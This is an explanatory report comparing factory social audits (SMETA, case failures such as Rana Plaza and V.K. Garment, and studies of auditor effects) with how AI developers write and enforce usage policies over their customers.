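# What factory code-of-conduct audits teach about enforcing AI usage policies

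## Factory audits and AI usage policies: who checks whom

Brands that sell clothes, shoes, toys and electronics have written rules on labour, safety and the environment that their suppliers must follow, called codes of conduct. Since the 1990s, brands have used these codes, along with private workplace inspections called social audits that check compliance with them, to govern factories they buy from but do not own. Companies that train AI models and offer them to others, known as developers, now write similar rules. These usage policies define what customers may do with a model, and the developers themselves police compliance. Outside auditors have also begun to examine the developers.

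Factory audits have been around for some thirty years, and researchers have studied them closely. Their weaknesses include factories that stage good conditions for the day of the visit. Whether the lessons carry over to AI depends a good deal on who writes the rule, who pays, and how much the checker gets to see in each arrangement.

### From exposé to audit industry

Levi Strauss issued the first supplier code of conduct in 1991, according to *The jeans icon Levi Strauss is also a pioneer of supply chain responsibility*, from Reuters Events. "Our competitors laughed at us," a company vice-president recalled two decades later. They expected the code to cost too much and disqualify too many suppliers. Nike sent its manufacturers a code in 1992, the second in the industry according to *Nike, Inc*, by Hartman and Werhane. Nike told factories to post the code in every major workspace in the workers'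 own language.

Most companies wrote their codes under pressure. The American Prospect's *Starbucks Solution* (2001) recounts that Wal-Mart adopted one after the American television programme Dateline filmed children working for its garment suppliers in Bangladesh, and that Toys "R" Us renounced child labour after a boycott of Chinese-made toys. Nike and Reebok were responding to Dutch and American protests. By this account, even Levi Strauss did not promise to deal solely with contractors who treated workers fairly until an exposé reported that its contractors on the Pacific island of Saipan virtually enslaved Chinese women and paid them less than the legal minimum.

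Brands were exposed to this kind of scandal because they had stopped making their own products. *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) reports that retailers and brands increasingly bought from supplier firms from the 1980s, which moved the legal duties of an employer onto the supplier. The brand's name stayed on the label. According to Brookings' *Business and Global Governance*, a code was meant to protect that name and reassure shoppers. Governments sometimes helped. The Clinton White House, for example, set up an Apparel Industry Partnership, whose code covered member companies' foreign contractors.

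Someone has to check whether factories follow a code of conduct. *The Apparel Industry Response to "Sweatshop" Concerns*, a review of codes from major American manufacturers and retailers, found them short on detail and particularly lax on monitoring and enforcement. Auditors took on that work, and their business grew along with outsourcing after the mid-1990s. By 2006, monitoring against codes was the principal approach of both global corporations and labour-rights groups, according to Locke, Qin and Brause (2006) in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards*, which drew on audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers. Apple's audits rose from 39 in 2007 to 640 in 2015. The audit firm LRQA alone now conducts over 25,000 social and environmental audits a year, according to its *SMETA* (2024).

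Private auditors have much less power than government inspectors. A labour inspector can usually impose penalties and, in some countries, start a prosecution. LeBaron and colleagues point out that a private auditor cannot even make a manager unlock a drawer, and has no way to protect a worker who speaks up from retaliation. Governments often publish what their inspectors find, while a private auditor's findings stay confidential to the client.

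### An ordinary audit

For years each brand sent its own auditors with its own checklist. An interviewee told LeBaron and colleagues that a fire extinguisher had to hang 36 inches from the ground for one audit and 32 inches for the next. In 2004 a group of retailers founded Sedex, a membership organisation, partly so that a factory could share one audit with several customers. Its method, SMETA, has become more common than any other kind of social audit, and firms carry out more than 40,000 of these audits a year, according to SAI Assurance's *SMETA Audits*. Auditors check factories against local law and the Base Code of the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, unions and charities.

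Under the Sedex (2024) procedure for suppliers, someone first requests an audit and chooses its type. The factory knows the date of an announced audit. A semi-announced audit falls within a window of at least three weeks, and an unannounced one comes without notice of the date. The visit must take place in a busy season, with at least 60 per cent of the peak workforce present. At least two weeks ahead, the audit firm sends the factory an agenda, a list of documents to have ready and a list of the managers it wants to meet.

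People disagree about how much warning a factory should get before an audit. The US Department of Labor's *Steps in an Audit* advises against telling anyone at the worksite the exact day of the visit, and offers a semi-announced audit, with a range of dates, as the alternative. In early 2025 Sedex proposed abolishing announced audits. Many buyers and auditors approved, but suppliers objected strongly, some because their personnel staff worked at another site and could not produce the paperwork without a fixed day. Almost half of those who replied by email thought the change unworkable. According to *Updates to SMETA guidance following external consultation* (2025), Sedex kept announced audits but made semi-announced ones the default, and now asks anyone who books an announced audit to record a reason.

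On the day of the audit, the auditor first meets senior managers, the heads of personnel and production, and any union or worker representatives, then tours the factory while the lines are running. Under Sedex's rules, the auditor chooses the route and may look wherever the audit requires. But LeBaron and colleagues found that in practice auditors can usually inspect only what the supplier chooses to show them.

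A factory of this size gets two auditor-days. The auditor then reads the files, time records and wage records of 26 workers, and interviews 26 workers, six alone and the rest in groups of five, in a private room with no manager present. The interviews take about six hours in total. The sample grows far more slowly than the workforce. Sedex recommends 135 interviews for a plant of 20,000 people, which is less than 1% of the workers.

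The auditor writes up each breach as a "non-compliance" and separately grades the factory's management systems, but does not pass or fail the factory. For each area of the code, the auditor looks at written procedures, the manager responsible, training and internal monitoring, and grades each on a four-step scale from "not addressed" to "robust management system". A factory whose procedures work well but are unwritten can get no higher than the second-lowest grade for them, on the reasoning that unwritten habits are lost when the people who hold them leave.

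At the closing meeting, the auditor and the factory review the findings and sign a corrective action plan, where the factory can also record any dispute. The plan sets a deadline for fixing each breach, usually 30 days or more, and states how the factory must prove the fix. For some problems, photographs or certificates sent through Sedex's website are enough. Others, such as working hours, require the auditor to return, generally within six months. The factory is responsible for remediation, which means correcting violations after they are found. The auditor may share good practice but may not act as the factory's consultant. Sedex sets no deadline for problems that a factory cannot solve without its buyers, and the auditor does not assess the factory's plan for fixing them.

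Sedex recommends a full audit every year for high-risk sites and every two years for medium-risk ones, but does not require this schedule. Sedex (2025) describes the audit as a "snapshot", and between audits the brand relies on the last report.

### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

The brand, an intermediate supplier or the factory itself may commission and pay for a SMETA audit. When the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement is called an auditee-pays model. A factory that books its own audit must choose a firm from Sedex's approved list and check what its customers require.

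Even when those customers don't pay for an audit, they can specify its type and frequency and add requirements of their own. LeBaron and colleagues found that brands that hire auditors give them strict instructions about when, where and how to audit. "We will audit as far down as the brand wants to go," one auditor told them. Many retailers want audits only of their direct suppliers, and expect those suppliers to check the subcontractors. But the suppliers the researchers met at a Chinese trade fair knew little about their subcontractors' practices, and many did no auditing.

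The audit firm uploads its report to Sedex within 15 days. The factory has a week to publish it to its customers on the platform, and if it does not, Sedex publishes the report automatically within 14 days of the upload. The public does not get a copy. Since there is no failing grade, each brand decides for itself whether to respond to a bad report by pressing for repairs, waiting, or taking its orders elsewhere. Brands and retailers increasingly make a valid report a condition of business, according to DQS's *Sedex SMETA Explained*.

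### Usage policies and how far they reach

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, sets rules for the people who use a model. It is separate from the training and filters that make the model refuse requests. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found that developers make them binding by writing them into either their terms of service or the licence that comes with the model. Klyman notes that European law requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose these policies but not to enforce them.

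Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the company's Claude models, bans some uses outright, such as designing weapons, running scams or tracking people without their consent. It allows others on conditions. If Claude produces a diagnosis or recommends whom to hire, a qualified person must review the output before anyone acts on it, and the individual concerned must learn that AI was involved. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow the company, which develops ChatGPT, to grant permissions to specific partners case by case. An outsider who reads the public policy therefore may not know which rules apply to a given customer.

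An AI developer's customer is often a business that builds a product on the model for its own users, such as a tutoring app. The developer may have no contract with the pupil who uses the app. The terms of xAI, which makes the Grok models, state that granting a customer access creates no direct contractual relationship with the customer's end users. The developer's contract instead places the obligation on the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow the customer and its users to use the service only in compliance with the usage policy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its app. If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and can suspend it directly if the customer is slow. OpenAI can also suspend the customer.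 If a use that breaches the agreement leads a third party to sue OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost.

OpenAI once required businesses to register the applications they built and, for a time, to wait for approval. It dropped registration in November 2022 and said it would instead monitor for violations, both automatically and manually.

The developer can be audited too. OpenAI's agreement mentions an independent firm's audit of the design and effectiveness of the company's security controls; a customer may ask for the report once a year and must keep it confidential. Outside auditors can also test what dangerous tasks the models can perform and how well their safeguards hold, or check whether the company has followed its own safety commitments. A clean security report doesn't establish any of this, and it doesn't directly show whether the developer enforces its usage policy.

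### Three relationships compared

| | Brand and factory | Developer and customer | Auditor and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | The brand, in its code of conduct | The developer, in its usage policy | A law, a standards body or the developer itself |
| Who pays whom | The brand pays the factory for goods; either may pay the auditor | The customer pays the developer | The developer usually pays the auditor |
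| What the checker can see | The site, some files and a sample of workers, for a few days | Often every input and output, as it happens | Whatever the developer opens to it |
| Who suffers from a violation | Mainly the factory's workers | Often outsiders, such as the victims of a scam; sometimes the user | Customers and the public |
| What sanction exists | A corrective plan; loss of orders | Warning, throttling, suspension, termination | A critical report; any penalty has to come from customers or a regulator |

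The first two columns differ in who pays whom. A brand pays the factory it polices and can threaten to stop. A developer collects fees from the customers it polices, so it loses revenue when it cuts one off for a violation.

The other main difference is what the checker can observe. Our 400-worker factory gets two auditor-days, perhaps once a year. A developer that runs the model on its own or rented servers handles every request as it arrives. Anthropic has a team that monitors use for violations, and OpenAI's agreement allows the company to use customers' content to enforce its policies. But a customer who downloads a model can run it without the developer seeing, a reseller may stand between the developer and the real user, and some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs. Even a complete log covers only what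 passes through the model. Anthropic can read the diagnosis that Claude wrote for a clinic, but the log may not show whether a doctor looked at it before the patient did.

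## Factories that passed their audits: case reports and investigations

An audit protects workers only if the auditor sees how the factory really runs, the checklist covers whatever is dangerous there, the auditor writes down what they find, and someone who reads the report acts on it. Investigators have documented audits that failed at each of these points. It helps to distinguish these failures because a fix for one often does nothing for another. For example, a surprise visit may catch a factory that hides its violations, but it won't help if the auditor's supervisor deletes the finding.

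### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

Human Rights Watch noted in *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) that two of the deadliest disasters in the clothing industry struck factories that social auditors had visited. One was a fire at Ali Enterprises in Karachi on 11 September 2012, which killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification firm RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a labour standard that covers pay, hours and child labour as well as health and safety. RINA had left the inspection to a Pakistani partner firm. When the fire spread, workers found exits locked and windows barred.

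SA8000 covers emergency exits, so the auditors either missed the danger or did not report it. A factory can unlock a door for the day of an audit, but barred windows are harder to hide, so deception by the factory is probably not the whole explanation. In 2020 a Pakistani court sentenced two men to death for starting the fire deliberately. An auditor could hardly have foreseen arson, but people need a way out of a fire whatever its cause.

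Survivors and relatives sued KiK, the German discount retailer that was the factory's main customer. A court in Dortmund dismissed the claim in 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had run out. The victims' association and several labour groups also filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that mediates disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The mediation ended in 2020 without an agreement. Neither proceeding produced a ruling on whether RINA had been negligent.

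Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, housed several garment factories, and its owner had added upper floors illegally. Cracks opened in the walls on 23 April 2013. Managers ordered workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories inside, and Bureau Veritas had audited another for the Canadian retailer Loblaw.

Neither firm had the job of testing whether the building would stand, and both said so in their defence. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organisation in Berlin, objected that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had nonetheless described the construction as good. If so, the auditors vouched for something they had not checked, and a buyer who read the report could easily have concluded that the building was safe.

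A complaint against TÜV Rheinland at Germany's National Contact Point ended in 2018 without an agreement. That year, in Das v. George Weston Limited, the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the dismissal of a claim against Loblaw and Bureau Veritas. Most of the claims were out of time under Bangladeshi law, and the court also held that the defendants owed the victims no duty of care. The audit's narrow scope therefore helped the auditor in court. Brands and unions responded to the collapse with the Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement that sent engineers into factories.

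### How a factory stages an audit

A factory that knows when the auditor is coming can prepare its building, paperwork and workers. Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current and former auditors, most with more than a decade in the job, and 23 people from clothing suppliers and brands. Many described these preparations in detail.

Some factories keep one set of books for themselves and another for auditors that shows shorter hours and higher wages. An auditor in Pakistan described false vouchers for salaries and benefits that workers had never received. Managers also coach workers to give answers that match the false records. Auditors compare interviews with records to catch lies, but a factory that falsifies both can pass a careful comparison.

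Managers also clear blocked exits and unlock doors for the length of the visit, and hide children or other people they employ illegally. Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates labour abuses, found false documents, coaching and hidden workers in its research on 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Factories can hire firms to help them prepare for audits. "There's an entire consulting industry that helps game the system," one experienced auditor told Human Rights Watch. He thought such firms were particularly common in China.

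Workers often have their own reasons to hide problems from auditors. Some managers tell them that a bad audit will cost the factory its orders. One worker who was being sexually harassed wanted the harassers to stop or leave, but did not want colleagues to lose their jobs over it. Migrant workers can also face deportation. In Transparentem's *I Came Here with So Many Dreams*, some workers at clothing factories in Mauritius said they had been threatened with deportation or other punishment for speaking about their experiences. A migrant whom the organisation calls Syed had gone hungry and grown weak because the food was so bad. "I would rather starve in Bangladesh," he said. A worker who fears deportation is unlikely to say that to an auditor who has ten minutes and a checklist.

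Auditors know about coaching and try to get round it. One auditor in Thailand and Myanmar gets no useful answers when he asks about overtime, so he asks whether people went to the pagoda on Sunday. Interviews away from the factory would be safer for workers, but they take time. Only 10 per cent of the 250 fashion brands in a 2020 survey reported that their audits included off-site interviews.

Harassment is especially hard for auditors to find because it leaves no records, such as wage slips, for them to compare. The audit firm ELEVATE, now part of LRQA, surveyed workers in Bangladesh by phone, and 30 per cent reported experiencing or witnessing sexual harassment. Its audits over the same period recorded inhumane treatment of any kind in 0.18 per cent of cases. The gap is very large, although the two figures count different things and so can't be used to calculate the share of harassment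 that audits miss. ELEVATE acknowledged that social audits "are not designed to capture" violations such as forced labour and harassment.

Some factories try to bribe the auditor instead. An auditor in India who had found many breaches at a plastics factory told Human Rights Watch that its managers offered him about US$1,210 for a "continuous compliance special arrangement", which he refused. In *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025), Canning recounts an informant's allegation that auditors from Intertek, a large British testing and inspection company, had taken bribes to overlook child labour at Samsung's Chinese suppliers. The informant reported this to Intertek on condition of anonymity, and a later lawsuit accused the company of revealing his name.

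### Findings that never reach the report

Commercial pressure can remove a finding from an audit report even when nobody pays a bribe. The pressure starts with the price of the audit. An academic analysis of one large supplier to 70 brands, quoted by Human Rights Watch, found that an audit cost between US$645 and US$3,700, and in nearly half the cases the brand made the factory pay.

That money pays for a day or two of auditing. One auditor contrasted this with an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included off-site interviews, and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said clients pay for that sort of work when a scandal reaches the front page or the United States threatens an import ban. On an ordinary audit, auditors cannot always confirm what they hear. An Indonesian auditor heard that a factory was ending the contracts of pregnant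 women, but the women had gone by the time he arrived, and he could not confirm it well enough to report it.

A factory that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. The owner of one audit firm said suppliers complain to him about previous auditors who were "very rigid" and mention that a flexible firm might get 50 or 100 more audits. Several auditors thought the pressure to be lenient was worst when the factory paid for its own audit.

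Brands pressure auditors too. One auditor in Myanmar sent her supervisor a report with more than 20 findings and got it back with nine. The Japanese brand that had commissioned the audit wanted the factory to pass. In another audit paid for by a brand, an auditor found a factory in Thailand testing workers for pregnancy, and the lead auditor told him to put the finding in an email and keep it out of the report. The Indonesian auditor once failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage, and later learned that the brand had hired a different firm. He estimated that clients had retaliated like this in about a fifth of his cases.

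So taking the choice of auditor away from the factory isn't enough, because a brand that needs the goods may want a clean report almost as much as the factory does.

### V.K. Garment: one visit and three accounts

Outsiders can rarely check an audit report against what the auditor saw. They can for V.K. Garment, a factory in Mae Sot, Thailand, that made clothes for Tesco's Thai business, because its workers went to court and the audit papers came out. Canning, who wrote for the advocacy group Partners for Dignity and Rights, drew on copies of the papers.

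Intertek audited the factory each year from 2017, using the SMETA method and semi-announced visits. Its auditors found no significant breaches in the first three years. In 2019 they recorded that everyone earned at least the minimum wage and that overtime was voluntary. Workers, most of them migrants from Myanmar, later disputed this and described working weeks of up to 99 hours. They said supervisors had rehearsed their answers with them, made them sign false payroll records and warned that a bad audit would close the factory. The managers were evidently able to prepare without knowing the exact date of a visit.

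By July 2020 a group of workers had attended labour-rights training with a local organisation, and they decided to tell the auditors the truth and bring their real payslips. Intertek's auditors wrote two reports from that visit, a standard SMETA report and a supplement for Tesco.

| | SMETA report | Supplement for Tesco |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-rate pay | No workers, "according to management information" | 9 of 25 workers interviewed |
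| Minimum wage | All workers receive it | Piece-rate workers have no guarantee of it |
| Pay records | Inconsistent, because of poor record-keeping | Two payslips about half the amount in the company's records |
| Managers | Cooperative throughout | Little cooperation; suspected coaching and possible falsification |

The auditors did write in the SMETA report that they could not fully verify wages and hours. But the version that went to V.K. Garment, which had paid for the report and owned it, left out the workers' accusations. The auditors had seen everything in the table and had the payslips, but what they wrote depended on who would read it.

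Managers held meetings to find out which workers had complained. On 21 August they told the workforce to reapply for their own jobs, and the next day they locked out the 134 who had refused.

When the workers complained to the Thai labour department, Intertek supplied its full reports in English and short summaries in Thai. Although its auditors had promised confidentiality, Intertek named one of the leading complainants in the summaries and stated that he had raised no concerns about his pay when interviewed. The man later explained that he had kept quiet because of threats. The department judged the workers' evidence unreliable, partly because of the summaries. The workers claimed 34.4 million baht in court. A labour court later awarded them about 6.8 million (US$198,000) in severance and nothing for unpaid wages. V.K. Garment had paid none of the award by June 2025.

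Former workers sued Tesco, Intertek and their Thai subsidiaries for negligence in England in December 2022. Intertek denies liability. According to Leigh Day, the workers' law firm, Intertek argues that it had no contract with the factory, the claimants or Tesco's Thai business, and that its Thai subsidiary followed industry standards and used auditors whom Tesco had approved. Tesco's former subsidiary says it had no involvement in employment conditions at the factory. Tesco has pointed to its "robust auditing process". If Intertek's subsidiary did follow industry standards, then an audit can meet those standards and still miss conditions like these for three years.

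The case has not reached trial. Browne Jacobson's *Supply chain liability overseas forced labour claims back in the news* reports that the High Court gave 131 claimants permission to serve an amended claim on Tesco and others. In late November 2026, the court had not yet decided whether the claims, by then from 129 workers, could proceed in England, according to IBTimes UK's *Workers Making Tesco Clothing Say They Worked 99-Hour Weeks* (2026). Earlier that month, the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, accused Tesco and Intertek of undermining the workers' efforts to obtain a remedy, according to Singsit's *WRC accuses Tesco and Intertek of hiding forced labour at Thai supplier* (2026).

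English courts did accept jurisdiction over a similar claim against the appliance maker Dyson. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *UK Courts* notes that Dyson settled in February 2026, before the liability trial planned for April 2027. The courts therefore never decided in that case what a company owes its suppliers' workers, and the case did not involve an audit firm.

### Second opinions at Hong Seng and Hulu

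Canning's other two cases concern a different service. The complaints were already public, and a brand hired someone to look into them.

Hong Seng Knitting, a Thai supplier to Nike with more than 3,000 workers, closed on some days during the pandemic in 2020 and had workers sign forms "requesting" unpaid leave. Thai law required it to pay at least 75 per cent of wages when it suspended work. Workers reported threats against those who refused to sign. The factory complained to the police about one critic's social media posts, and he fled to Myanmar with his wife and baby. The labour department ruled in favour of another worker, holding that signing the form did not mean agreeing to go without pay.

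For years, Nike cited an unpublished report it had commissioned from ELEVATE as evidence that the leave was voluntary. Nike and Georgetown University then hired the law firm DLA Piper, which reviewed documents from its clients but contacted no workers and treated coercion as outside its brief. Nike still announced that the review had found all workers properly paid.

The Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body that Nike had helped to found, investigated next. Its investigator, a law professor, interviewed 102 current workers, 100 of them at the factory, and concluded that there was no "serious or systemic threat of coercion". Her conclusion has some support. She asked nine workers about the meetings where managers pressed people to sign, and eight did not describe them as intimidating. Canning objects that people will say this inside a factory that punishes critics. Interviews held there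 can't settle the question either way. In 2025, after years of student protest, Nike offered double the compensation that the association had recommended, largely as paid leave.

At Hulu Garment in Cambodia, managers gave workers a sheet with a payslip attached and told them to sign it with a thumbprint to get their pay. The text under the payslip was a resignation letter, and signing it would cost them their severance. More than 300 people protested the next day. Amazon, one of the factory's customers, hired the consultancy Impactt, whose investigators found that workers had been "unable to give free, prior and informed consent". But the investigators also described the episode as a choice between resigning and staying suspended, and calculated a lower severance than the Worker Rights Consortium had. The consortium calculated that 456 workers were owed US$1.1 million, and they were still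 waiting for it in 2025.

Canning campaigns against this industry and prints no reply from ELEVATE or Impactt on the two cases. ELEVATE's report is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether its investigators missed the coercion or discounted it.

### When nobody acts

Sometimes auditors do report violations. Intertek's reports on Brightway, a Malaysian glove maker, listed 61 breaches of ethical standards and 50 of Malaysian labour law. Nineteen months later, inspectors found migrant workers living in squalor, which a government minister called modern slavery. Intertek had written in the summaries at the front of its reports that the factory used no forced labour, and company officials quoted those summaries in their defence.

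Auditors told Human Rights Watch that brands often do nothing with the audit reports they receive. One met a brand's representative a year after her audit and realised that he had never read the report. Another said that brands lack the staff to follow up, and that their purchasing departments have more influence than the people responsible for labour standards. Fixing the problems also costs money. After Transparentem found risks of forced labour at eight Malaysian garment factories, it contacted 46 brands that bought from them. 34 agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed towards repaying the recruitment fees that migrant workers had paid.

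Audits usually don't cover the brand's own conduct. When managers blamed excessive overtime on a brand's delivery dates, one auditor tried to add a few lines about it under "Observations". Her supervisor removed them because the brand's purchasing was out of scope.

| Case | Where the audit or review failed |
|---|---|
| Ali Enterprises | Violation hidden, or seen and not reported |
| Rana Plaza | Violation outside scope |
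| V.K. Garment, 2017 to 2019 | Violation hidden |
| V.K. Garment, 2020 | Seen but left out of the SMETA report; reported to Tesco, with no remedy for the workers |
| Hong Seng | Coercion outside the law firm's scope; threats reported by the Fair Labor Association but discounted |
| Hulu | Lack of consent reported but not acted on |
| Brightway | Violations reported but not acted on, under a reassuring summary |

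Better access would have helped only with the violations that factories hid. An AI developer that can read its customers' requests still has to record the violations it finds and act on them.

### Why the cases give no rate

All of these cases came to light because a fire, a protest or a lawsuit drew investigators to the factory, and they then worked backwards to the audit. When an auditor notices a locked exit and the manager keeps it unlocked from then on, nobody writes a report about it. The interviews have a similar bias, since Human Rights Watch spoke to auditors who were willing to talk about their industry's faults. One auditor's guess about a fifth of his own cases is also weak evidence about other auditors' cases.

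The cases are good evidence that each kind of failure happens, and of how it happens, but they are not enough to work out whether V.K. Garment was one bad audit in ten or one in a thousand. To estimate that rate, researchers need records of audits chosen without regard to how they turned out.

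## What thousands of audit records show

Audit firms keep records of ordinary visits as well as those that end in court. Researchers have persuaded several firms and brands to share these records, often on condition of anonymity. The records avoid the main weakness of the case reports, which were chosen because something went wrong. But the records contain only what auditors wrote down. If a factory's count of violations falls from nine to five, the factory may have fixed four problems, hidden four, or met a more lenient auditor. An AI developer's count of suspended accounts is similarly ambiguous, because it depends on how hard the developer looked.

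### The same factory, a different auditor

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, tried to isolate the auditor's effect on the number of violations recorded. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, using records from 2004 to 2009 supplied by one of the world's largest social audit firms. About 70 per cent of the audits took place in China. They counted violations in areas such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety, but left out union rights, partly because auditors interpret those rules differently from country to country. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

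Suppose one team reports eight violations at a factory and another team reports five at a factory across town. The second team may be lenient, or the second factory may be better. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself. They used only factories with at least two audits and gave each one its own baseline, which absorbs whatever stays constant about it, such as its industry and location. They also adjusted for the year, the number of earlier audits, the size of the team and whether the visit was a follow-up. In simplified form, their model is:

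log(expected violations) = factory baseline + b₁ × (returning auditor) + b₂ × (supplier pays) + other terms

Audit teams with a returning member reported about 4 per cent fewer violations. The coefficient for a returning auditor was −0.043, and a coefficient b multiplies the expected count by e^b, which here is about 0.96.

The comparison would still mislead if the firm sent its strictest auditors to factories where it expected many violations. Managers said they staffed audits according to language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor. The records are consistent with their account, since training varied almost as much among teams sent to the same factory as between factories. If the choice of team is close to accidental, a lower violation count probably reflects the team. The staffing results are therefore stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, but auditors were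 not assigned at random, and Short and colleagues could not rule out hidden differences.

| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | No returning member | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or an agent paid | The buyer paid | 8% fewer |
| All-female team | All-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | 7% more |
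| One more training course for the best-trained member | One course fewer | 2% more |
| Unannounced visit | Announced visit | 3% more, but statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Each difference is small, but they can add up. If the effects combine as they do in the model, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would report about 18 per cent fewer violations (about one fewer at an average factory) than a mixed-gender team with no returning members, paid by the buyer.

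Experience helped audit teams find more violations, up to a point. The model predicts 6.1 violations when the team's longest-serving member has been at the firm for two years and 6.7 at six or seven years, by which point the curve is flat. Training in skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll also made a detectable difference, but graduate degrees did not.

The records don't show why these differences arise. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may look where they looked last time. Several managers at audit firms liked to send the same person back, because someone who knows the site finishes sooner and costs less. Auditors said in interviews that factory workers are mostly women and talk more openly to other women, which might explain the difference between male and female teams. Short and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on the workforce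 at each factory.

The result on payment needs more caution than the results on staffing. Buyers nearly always decided who paid, and according to interviews they did not consider a factory's violation record when deciding. This makes it less likely that the factories paying for their own audits were systematically better or worse than the rest. But the model adjusts for the buyer's home country, not the individual buyer. A strict brand might both pay for its own audits and demand thorough ones, in which case part of the 8 per cent would come from the brand's instructions. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Short, Toffel and Hugill still treat the result as support for the view that factories should not pay their auditors.

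Unannounced visits made surprisingly little difference. But when Short and colleagues dropped each factory's first recorded audit, the gap between announced and unannounced visits grew to about 8 per cent and became statistically significant. The records therefore give some support to unannounced visits, though the size of the benefit depends on which audits are included.

Who employs the auditor may matter too. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global apparel brand sourced its auditors. The brand's own employees recorded more violations, which Palmarozzo takes as a sign of better audits. That is reasonable if auditors miss real violations more often than they report false ones, and the cases of hidden and deleted findings suggest they do.

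The percentages describe how far some auditors fall short of others, not how much auditors miss altogether. Even the best team in the data may have seen only part of what went on. If every team overlooks sexual harassment, for example, the model will show no difference between teams.

### How often the information is unreliable

Even a good auditor can write a false report if the factory's payrolls are false. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, and his colleagues examined 40,458 audits and found that about 45 per cent rested on falsified or unreliable information. They spent two years winning the trust of companies and other groups, and signed nondisclosure agreements to get the data, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*.

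The Toronto Star reported in *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* that the audits came from one unnamed "leading auditing company" and dated from 2011 to 2017. They covered about a dozen countries very unevenly, with 31,652 audits in China and India alone. More than half of those were unreliable, so the share in the remaining countries combined must have been below about 30 per cent. A firm with fewer Chinese and Indian clients would probably have had a lower overall share of unreliable audits. For apparel factories alone, the share was 41 per cent.

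The Conversation attributes unreliable audits to inaccurate information given to auditors, but it does not give the test that the researchers used to classify an audit as unreliable. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the more reliable ones, which supports the classification. Forged time sheets and payrolls would produce this pattern, while careless bookkeeping would not be expected to make the factory look better so consistently.

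The researchers also found a supplier that received very different judgments from the same audit firm in the same period. This is only one example, and a change of audit team could explain some of the difference.

The 45 per cent figure could overstate or understate the rate of deliberate deception. It includes information that was unreliable for other reasons but presumably leaves out forgeries good enough to fool everyone, and nobody knows which error is larger. The data are also confidential, so other researchers cannot easily check how the Cornell team sorted the audits.

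An auditor who can't prove that a factory lied can still report that its records look unreliable. The brand can learn something from that report as long as it doesn't treat the reported hours and wages as facts.

The unreliable audits also make it harder to measure progress. Kuruvilla's *Private regulation of labor standards in global supply chains* (2021) tracks violations over seven years using only the more than 20,000 audits judged reliable. This excludes the worst data, but factories that show auditors their real records may well differ from those that don't, so a trend among the first group may not hold for the second.

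### Whether audited factories get better

In the records that Short and colleagues studied, auditors reported fewer violations at factories' later audits. The average was 9.1 at a factory's first recorded audit, 5.4 at its third and 4.4 at its sixth or later. Part of that decline could come from buyers dropping bad factories before they reach a sixth audit. But when the researchers compared each factory with itself over time, they still found 2.8 fewer violations at the fourth audit than at the first. The factories had either improved or become better at passing audits.

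The Cornell team found much less change in its own data. The average number of violations per audit hardly changed between 2011 and 2018, according to *Are audits effective in reducing risks?* (2021), by the company Labor Solutions. Both results can be true, because the overall average can stay flat while each factory's own count falls if new factories with many violations keep joining the pool. In that case, a brand could underrate its programme by judging it on the overall average, or overrate it by looking only at its long-standing suppliers.

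Locke and colleagues found a more discouraging pattern at individual factories when they studied Nike's ratings of 800 factories in 51 countries, from audits carried out between 1998 and 2005. *Trying to secure decent working conditions* (Lindholm, 2017) reports that compliance did not change at 44 per cent of the suppliers, got worse at 36 per cent and improved at 20 per cent. Nike was investing heavily in audits at the time.

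It is still hard to say what went wrong at those factories. The ratings came from Nike's own audits and reduced each factory to one overall score. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm point out in *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?* that a flat score could mean a factory had fixed nothing, or had fixed some problems and developed others. The ratings also don't show what would have happened without audits. Nike's record may not be typical, either. The paper cites research on suppliers to the computer maker HP, and those suppliers improved substantially in 12 of the 20 areas studied.

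Egels-Zandén and Lindholm looked for better data at the Fair Wear Foundation, a Netherlands-based organisation whose board is split equally between industry associations and labour groups. Its audits are unusually thorough. Three local specialists spend an average of 9.5 person-days on a factory and interview workers off site before the visit, although the factory knows the date in advance. Fair Wear supplied all 288 reports from its audits of 229 factories between 2004 and 2012. It had audited 43 of the factories more than once, with an average of 26 months between the first two visits.

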